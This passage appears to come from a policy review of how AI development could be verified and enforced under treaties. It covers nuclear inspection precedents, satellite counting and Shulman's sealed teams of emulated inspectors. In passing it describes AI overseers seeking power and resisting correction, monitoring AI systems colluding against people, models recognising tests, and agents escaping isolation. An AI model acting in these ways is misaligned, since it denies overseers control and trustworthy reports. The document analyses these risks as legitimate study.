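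As AI systems take over the research, more of it will happen on chips that inspectors can monitor. But a system able to do that research would be dangerous even without further training, so inspectors would also have to check what people used it for. Scher and colleagues consider such checks more invasive and wanted to halt development before they became necessary. Judging by Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI now does, they may become necessary soon.

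### What else inspectors would learn

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 military technologies to find out why states can control some by agreement but not others. They asked how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, which affects how closely inspectors have to look. They also asked how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how many other secrets inspectors might discover.

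| Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely do people use it? | Examples | Prospects for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | For a few purposes | Long-range missiles | Good |
| No | For a few purposes | Nuclear technology | Possible with intensive inspections |
| Yes | For many purposes | Warships, aircraft | Possible with limited access |
| No | For many purposes | Drones, cyberweapons, anti-satellite weapons | Very poor |

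Vaynman and Volpe call the last category a "dead zone", and AI seems to belong there. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, observe that the same model can write a legal brief and, hours later, help with a phishing campaign, without any change an inspector could notice. This is a serious objection to any agreement that bans only military AI. It is weaker against the MIRI draft, which would ban large training runs whatever their purpose, so inspectors would only have to measure their size. But states would also lose the civilian benefits of larger models.

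A ban on all large training runs does not protect secrets from inspectors. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, points out that one data centre may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. Inspectors checking the size of a training run might learn how quickly the country could mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks were and how its best laboratory worked.

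Daley considers a more modest agreement than MIRI's, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without limiting their size. He warns that even here, fear of spying and doubt about compliance could reinforce each other. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see. The restrictions leave doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis software helps inspectors find violations, but it also helps them learn other things from the data they have kept, perhaps years later.

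In the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers came from political judgements about how much doubt was acceptable, not from seismologists. Some doubt was unavoidable because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Opponents of a full ban also pointed out that a country could cheat by muffling an explosion in a large cavern. This was physically possible, but how well it would have worked depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

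Daley recommends monitoring equipment that lets the inspected country check exactly what information leaves the building. He also wants both sides to test such equipment together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests and developed methods that the 1996 test ban treaty adopted, but the work took two decades. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing.

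Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic that countries can prove compliance while keeping secrets. Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement: treaties that stop countries from getting nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. The strongest inspection system for each kind has no known major failure. This record is weaker evidence than it sounds because it can't include violations that went completely undetected, but the systems did catch the few serious attempts to cheat that came to light.

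Baker argues that states have accepted comparable intrusions before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which was surely more sensitive than the address of a data centre. Baker thinks that, with some preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking large training runs would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Engineers would have to develop secure ways to check how people used chips without exposing their data, and governments would have to set up a limited system that they could expand quickly.

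Nuclear inspectors had time to learn from their mistakes. The IAEA's early system concentrated on facilities that countries had declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, and governments greatly strengthened the system as a result. If breakout with AI is fast and decisive, there might be no chance to fix the inspection system after a first failure, so it would need to be strong from the start.

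Dodge and Hochberg's more basic objection is that China would sign an agreement and break it. They argue that American law would make the United States comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that China did not. They also think China favours arms control because it is behind in chips and leading models and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and what they regard as an extremely poor Soviet and Russian record of compliance. Baker reports the more favourable view that the two nuclear superpowers mostly complied with the limits on their arsenals.

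The German case was a failure of response more than of detection. By Dodge and Hochberg's own account, the other countries knew what Germany was doing but lacked the will to stop it, so better inspectors would not have helped. The same could happen with AI if governments had evidence of a breach but did not want to risk a war over it.

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chip-making machines, cloud computing and expertise rather than sign a treaty. They admit that the present controls leak. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Such leaks make a treaty harder to verify, but they also weaken Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, because both require governments to know where the chips go. A treaty would at least let inspectors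 look inside China, although a determined government might still hide chips from them.

### Where governments stand

By late 2026 no treaty limited the training of AI models or gave foreign inspectors access to data centres. The two leading countries took very different public positions. Dodge and Hochberg report that Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about the opportunities of AI, not its safety. In July of that year the Trump administration published an action plan called *Winning the Race*. Within days the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, presented a plan for international cooperation and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg regard the Chinese proposals as an attempt to write the rules in China's favour. Even on a more charitable reading, creating a new organisation would fall far short of allowing inspectors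 into Chinese data centres.

These positions give little support to Shulman's hope that the danger would bring leaders together. They do not refute it, because Shulman was writing about leaders who took the danger seriously, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt development.

MIRI therefore suggests starting with smaller steps. The two countries could promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, set up secure channels between senior officials, and tell each other about major training runs. They could then test inspection methods together and negotiate limits. Advance notice of training runs is close to what Daley has in mind. It would give rivals earlier warning, and it requires much less of both sides than a halt because neither country would have to give up its place in the race.

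Daley thinks states are most likely to exchange such warnings when neither can be sure that a lead will last. A leading state that accepted Shulman and Armstrong's account of an intelligence explosion would have good reason to keep its progress secret, unless it feared an accident more than it valued winning. Evidence that an intelligence explosion was near could therefore make the trailing state more eager for an agreement and the leading state less willing to sign one.

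## Designs for AI inspectors and AI enforcement

Human inspectors of AI projects would have to watch researchers as well as chips, and they could take a country's secrets home. Early writers hoped that AI could do the job better. In 2009, Shulman suggested using early AI systems to search surveillance data for forbidden research. In 2010, he described digital minds that could inspect a rival country without revealing its secrets. In 2011, he and Armstrong suggested that a country with a decisive lead in AI might use it to impose safety rules on everyone else. These proposals differ widely in how much power they give AI and how much trust in it they require.

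### Software that sifts surveillance data

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the 2009 proposal would get its data from large-scale surveillance and wiretapping. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites the same paper for the claim that private developers find it harder to stay hidden as government surveillance improves.

The software's usefulness depends on how many people it monitors. Suppose 20 people are working on a secret project, and the software flags 99 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else. If it monitors 20,000 people with the necessary skills, it flags about 220, of whom about 20 are involved. Investigators could check them all in a few weeks. If it monitors a billion people, it flags about 10 million innocent ones. The software would therefore be much more useful for screening a short list of suspects than for the mass surveillance Shulman had in mind, although a short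 list might leave out people working on the project.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also doubted that the public would accept mass surveillance for the sake of AI risk alone. They cited Mark Walker's warning that people would sabotage a system that invaded their privacy too much. Walker suggested that the system could automatically remove private details, such as pictures of people, and keep signs of danger, such as pictures of bombs. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that this probably wouldn't work, because researchers have repeatedly identified individuals in supposedly anonymous data. Separating private details from signs of danger would be even harder with AI, because the evidence would be code and conversations that look much like those of lawful research.

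Others wanted citizens to be able to watch the authorities in return. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that if surveillance became common for other reasons, governments might use it to police AI too. Miller had already noticed that intelligence agencies were investing heavily in AI to analyse the data they collected.

Surveillance of this sort mainly helps a government police its own territory. China, for example, would not let American software read its citizens' messages, so rivals have to rely largely on what they can see from outside.

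### Counting bombers from space

Nuclear arms control now faces the same difficulty. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. The United States had not responded to a Russian offer to keep to the main limits informally, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The pandemic had already interrupted inspections of bases in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*.

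A few months before the treaty expired, Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, proposed keeping its limits and checking them by satellite. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would monitor air bases, and an AI program would find, classify and count the nuclear bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would point sharper optical cameras at the aircraft to read the identification codes painted on them. Inspectors at home would then compare the codes with the locations the other country had declared.

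Missiles would require more cooperation. Each country would open silo doors when satellites passed over and give notice before loading a missile. Morić and Korda cite an estimate that loading one large Russian missile takes about 12 hours, so satellites would have to pass more often than every 12 hours to catch a country loading one without notice. The host would take the cover off a missile's nose so that satellites could count the warheads. This count would only be a maximum for that missile, because the satellites could not distinguish a real warhead from a decoy. A maximum is often enough, since a country has little reason to claim more warheads than it has.

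Relying on satellites has a good precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union observed the limits of SALT II, signed in 1979, until 1986, although the US Senate never ratified the treaty and neither side could count on inspections. Large construction projects have since become even harder to hide. Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* that researchers using public information discovered 320 new missile silos in China in 2021.

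Governments have been slow to hand this work to AI. *Sensing the Threat* (2026), from the American think tank SCSP, reports that software for detecting changes and tracking objects in satellite images is mature, but that American intelligence and defence organisations still depend mostly on human analysts.

Software that counts mobile launchers for a treaty could also help an attacker find them. Morić and Korda partly deal with this by having countries mark and display their launchers only at base. Crews could cover or remove the markings before going on patrol, so the launchers would still be hard to find in a war. Satellites are also vulnerable, and the European Leadership Network points out that New START's ban on interfering with the other side's satellites expired with the treaty. Any agreement that relied on satellites would have to restore that ban.

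Satellites could help find data centres that were undeclared under an AI treaty, but they could not show what the chips inside were doing. That would require a human or machine inspector inside the building.

### Inspectors made from copies

Shulman designed his inspectors for a world of whole brain emulations. He imagined two countries that distrust each other, each governed by copies from its own superorganism, the kind of self-sacrificing group that he thought might accept enormous losses in a nuclear war. Both countries want a treaty to restrict a dangerous technology, but it will fail unless each can inspect the other.

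Each country would contribute copies of its own emulations to a joint team. The team would run inside an open-source program that protected its members from tampering. Every member could examine the incoming sensor feeds and would have its own way to alert the world to a violation. Apart from these alerts, the team could send only short, public messages. The program would regularly return the members to an earlier saved state, erasing everything they had learned since.

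| Feature | Fear that it answers |
|---|---|
| Joint team with copies from every party | The other side's inspectors will lie about what they find |
| Open-source program that prevents tampering | The host will alter the inspectors, or the programmers have hidden a back door |
| Sensor feeds that all members can inspect | The host will show the team a false picture |
| Separate alarm for each member | Other members will suppress evidence of a violation |
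| Short, public messages | Inspectors will send military secrets home in code |
| Regular return to a saved state | Inspectors will remember secrets or gradually change their loyalties |

The main advantage of this design is that neither country has to trust the other's inspectors. The United States, for example, would have to trust only its own copies and the program running them. Shulman suggested checking the loyalty of emulations with exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of their software. A country could then make as many copies as it liked of any emulation that passed, and delete or reset each copy before its values could change.

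Shulman's separate alarms also have an advantage over MIRI's draft treaty because nobody can veto them. Under the treaty, either the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

If the American copy reported a Chinese violation and the Chinese copy denied it, other countries would not know whether China had cheated or the United States wanted an excuse to attack. The American copy could settle the matter by releasing what it had seen, but the rule about short messages exists to prevent that. A larger team would help. If ten countries had copies on the team and eight of those copies reported a violation, it would be much less likely to be invented.

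Erasing the inspectors' memories would also prevent them from comparing what they see over time. Morić and Korda explain that New START's inspectors looked for inconsistencies over a long period instead of trying to catch each act of cheating. An inspector that forgot everything each evening could not notice a data centre using slightly more power every month. The program could keep a record for the next day's inspectors, but somebody could then steal the secrets in it.

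Adding copies of the same AI inspector would not make mistakes much rarer. If ten independent inspectors each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a violation, the chance that all of them miss it is one in ten billion. Ten identical copies looking at the same data will probably all miss it or all see it, so the chance that all of them miss it stays close to 10 per cent. Inspectors from different countries would be less alike, which is another reason to have a mixed team.

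### What an inspector could give away

The limit on messages makes it possible to calculate the most an inspector could reveal. Suppose the team sends one report a day, at a fixed time and in a fixed form, and the report can only be "violation" or "no violation". Each report carries at most one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. A year of reports reveals at most 365 bits, or about 46 characters of ordinary computer text. A daily written report of 1,000 characters could carry almost 3 million bits a year.

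The true limit could be far below 365 bits. If the first report of a violation stops the series and starts an investigation, a year has only 366 possible outcomes, because the alarm can come on any one of the 365 days or not at all. Identifying which outcome occurred takes only about 8.5 bits.

More sites would mean more leakage. If 10,000 data centres each had a team that sent its own one-bit daily report, the upper limit would be 3.65 million bits a year. One combined report for the whole country would lower the limit to 365 bits, but nobody would know which data centre to investigate.

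Some bits also matter much more than others. A government might worry more about a single bit that revealed whether its missile warning system worked than about a million bits describing its offices. The calculation shows that Shulman's inspectors could not smuggle out a weapon design or the files of a trained AI model in their daily reports, but they could still reveal something important. It also applies only if information can leave the program in no other way.

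### How inspection could turn into world government

Shulman thought countries could scale up these methods until they had joined many superorganisms into a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Software can be written almost anywhere, so inspectors looking for forbidden software would have to look almost everywhere. The team Shulman described would observe and test everyone in the world for violations, and new countries could join by adding their own copies to it. If the members then gave the team the power to stop violations as well as report them, no single country could resist it.

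Such an inspection body would not be a singleton as Bostrom defined it, because a singleton also controls things like taxes and territory. But a body that could see everything and overpower anyone would have little difficulty acquiring those powers. Bostrom expected better surveillance, lie detection and AI to make a singleton easier to create, while widespread use of cryptography might make some kinds harder to create. He also thought a catastrophe could increase support for one, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars.

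Shulman wanted a singleton mainly because he feared that fierce economic competition would force emulations to accept risky changes to their own minds in order to survive. After enough of these changes, the population might have nothing left that people today would value. Countries that only wanted to prevent a nuclear war or a race to build AI would not need a singleton.

### Enforcement by whoever wins

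In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong suggested a way to enforce safety rules that does not need a treaty. They thought early AI systems might give some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe. Those powers could then use the systems to enforce the rules, giving everyone a chance to "go slow" on the more advanced AI that came next.

This could reduce the risk of a later accident, but it would come too late to prevent the race, or an attack by a country that feared losing it. The losers would also have to live under the winner's rules. Losing would be much less frightening if they could be sure the winner would only enforce safety, but the winner cannot bind itself in advance. Shulman and Armstrong also expected the most cavalier powers to take the lead, so the country able to slow things down might be the one least interested in doing so.

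Some writers wanted an AI system to handle enforcement. *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?*, a post on LessWrong, suggested a limited system whose only goal would be to stop anything from seizing the world's computers until researchers worked out how to build a safe and much more powerful AI.

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a far more powerful guardian. He called the AI Nanny mildly superhuman, though it might surpass humans in intelligence by as much as humans surpass apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its work, helping to abolish disease and scarcity, and avoiding anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence,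 and it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel disliked the idea of an AI Nanny and compared it to government, which he thought offensive but necessary. He argued that nobody can halt technological progress, that this progress lets small groups do increasing damage, and that people are becoming less able to keep watch. He also thought an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely lead humanity through an intelligence explosion. If these claims are right, and the aim is not to hold back technology permanently, as he wished, then a temporary guardian is a reasonable choice.

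In a 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel connected the AI Nanny to Chalmers's motivational defeaters, the reasons people might choose not to build far more intelligent machines. People could use an AI Nanny to make that choice and keep to it. The paper allows for a version that either delays an intelligence explosion or prevents it forever.

Goertzel saw two ways to set up an AI Nanny. The most powerful governments could cooperate much more closely, or one party could install it without asking anyone else. The second way resembles Shulman and Armstrong's suggestion, except that the winner hands its power to a machine. A rival that discovered such a project would have the same reason to attack it as to attack any other attempt to dominate the world.

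Goertzel and Pitt also considered a network of AI systems that would watch one another and stop any of them from suddenly gaining too much power. The network would spread power more widely than the AI Nanny does, and a fault in one system would be less disastrous. But it would work only while the systems were fairly evenly matched. If one of them began an intelligence explosion and pulled far ahead in a few weeks, the others might detect it but be unable to stop it. The systems might also cooperate against the people they were supposed to protect.

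### Hanson's objections

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argued that Shulman had greatly overestimated the benefits of shared values. Organisms and small teams often share values closely, but nations and species do so much less. Hanson took this as evidence that keeping values uniform across a large system is hard, because its parts adapt to different conditions. Shared values also do not guarantee cooperation, since people who want exactly the same thing can still coordinate badly.

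Hanson also thought that copying a single mind would slow innovation. If copies of one emulation learn different jobs, it may be impossible to merge what they learn into one mind, and a generalist may be worse at each job than a specialist. Selecting minds for extreme loyalty might also reduce other abilities, perhaps mental agility. Property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains that Shulman expected, and an emulation could agree before its creation to end its life when it could no longer pay its way. Hanson concluded that emulations might form somewhat larger organisations than people do, but he saw no reason to expect a worldwide one.

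These objections are strong against a world run by superorganisms but weaker against the inspectors. An inspector does one narrow job for a short time, so it hardly matters if its copies are bad at inventing things. Hanson's alternative also depends on courts. Contracts between companies work because a government enforces them, but no government has authority over both the United States and China, a problem Shulman's inspectors were meant to help solve.

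In *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, a LessWrong discussion, Shulman replied that he thought emulations would probably not come before other kinds of advanced AI. His paper explored what would follow if they did, and he thought some of its points would apply to other AI as well. Another participant had suggested that a powerful monopolies commission could break up any organisation that threatened to take over. Shulman answered that a commission strong enough to do this would itself be a singleton.

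That is a good reply to the commenter, but it does not answer most of Hanson's case. Another participant singled out Hanson's doubt that the values of a large mind can easily be separated from the rest of it, and thought this alone would undermine Shulman's argument if true. The doubt also matters for inspectors, because if nobody can isolate the part of a mind that determines its loyalties, observing the software directly will not reveal much about them.

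### Permanent dictatorship

Both Shulman's 2010 paper and the 2011 abstract cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote in 2008 about the danger of a totalitarian government that never ended. Caplan argued that past totalitarian regimes softened or collapsed largely because a leader died and the successor was less committed, as happened after Stalin and Mao. Freer countries next door also showed people that life could be better. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, and new technology might solve the problem of succession. Caplan guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that such a government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

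Shulman's copies would remove most of the remaining obstacles. A dictator could fill the army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of one loyal mind, replace each copy before it began to have doubts, and assign a watcher to every resident. Shulman recognised that this could create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism", though he noted that the same methods could enforce a liberal democratic constitution.

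Goertzel's safeguards, the 200-year limit and the rule about majorities, depend on the AI Nanny continuing to interpret its instructions as people intended. He admitted that there was no perfect way to ensure this. Shulman's joint team has a better safeguard because power stays divided, and each country's copies can expose an abuse by the others. This protects governments from each other, but it would not help a dissident whom every government on the team wanted to silence.

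A more limited inspection system would carry much less of this danger. If inspectors could enter only large data centres and report only on the size of training runs, a dictator who captured the system would learn very little about anyone's opinions.

### Can anyone check an inspector's loyalty?

Sotala and Yampolskiy noticed a circularity in plans to integrate advanced AI into society. Such plans need strong enforcement, which humans and narrow AI will not be able to provide alone as AI becomes more powerful. Safe advanced AI would have to provide it, but people who knew how to build that would already have solved much of the problem. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore preferred to concentrate on making AI safe.

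According to *Nanny AI*, an entry on LessWrong's wiki, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a similar objection. They thought that programming a safe AI Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a much more intelligent AI friendly to humans. Goertzel found it implausible that an AI Nanny would be as hard to build as that more intelligent AI, because an AI that repeatedly redesigns itself has to keep its goals through every redesign, whereas the AI Nanny would hardly change.

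Goertzel is probably right that an AI Nanny would be easier, but it might still be far too hard. He dismissed the worry that it would seek power, arguing that this tendency applies mainly to AI systems competing with rivals of similar strength. Shulman and Armstrong relied on the broader argument that more resources help with almost any goal, even without competitors. An AI Nanny with slightly wrong goals would already control the world's surveillance and robots, and it would resist correction unless it recognised its mistake.

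The circularity is much less serious when the AI has less power. A program that counts bombers needs to be accurate but not loyal, and people can check its counts against the pictures. One of Shulman's inspectors does need to be loyal, but if it fails, the result is a missed violation or a false alarm. That could be very serious, but other inspectors might correct the error.

An important advantage of using emulations as inspectors is that a government could choose to emulate a person whose character it had known for 30 years. Today's AI models have no such history, but they make some other features of Shulman's design easy to implement. Developers can already run many copies of the same model and start each one from the same saved state. In principle, an American model and a Chinese model could run inside the same sealed program and monitor the same data.

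Shulman's loyalty tests do not yet work well enough on AI to vet inspectors or enforcers. A staged situation is useful only if the subject does not know it is staged, and leading models can often recognize a test. Models are also hard to keep isolated, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face. A sealed program for inspectors would have to be much more secure.

A government also could not make an inspector safe by keeping it weak, because the inspector has to be able to see through the host's attempts to deceive it. An AI that can do this may also be able to deceive the government that sent it.

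Until the tests improve, Beijing would have little reason to accept an American company's assurance that its model would inspect honestly. Under Shulman's design, Beijing would not have to rely on that assurance because it would contribute its own model, but it would have the same difficulty checking that model.

Current work on verification is more modest than any of the early designs. Panda's *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) draws lessons for AI from the history of nuclear verification. It recommends preparing the technical work now, even if the political opportunity seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) announces a project to find agreements on AI and nuclear weapons that China and different American leaders might accept. Its premise is that there may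 be more room for cooperation on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field.

Technical experts could start with the parts of Shulman's design that require no trust in AI, such as the open-source program, the shared sensor feeds and the short public messages. These resemble the monitoring equipment that Daley wants the United States and China to test together. Such a system could use an ordinary program to count the arithmetic operations in a training run, so nobody would need to verify an AI's loyalty.
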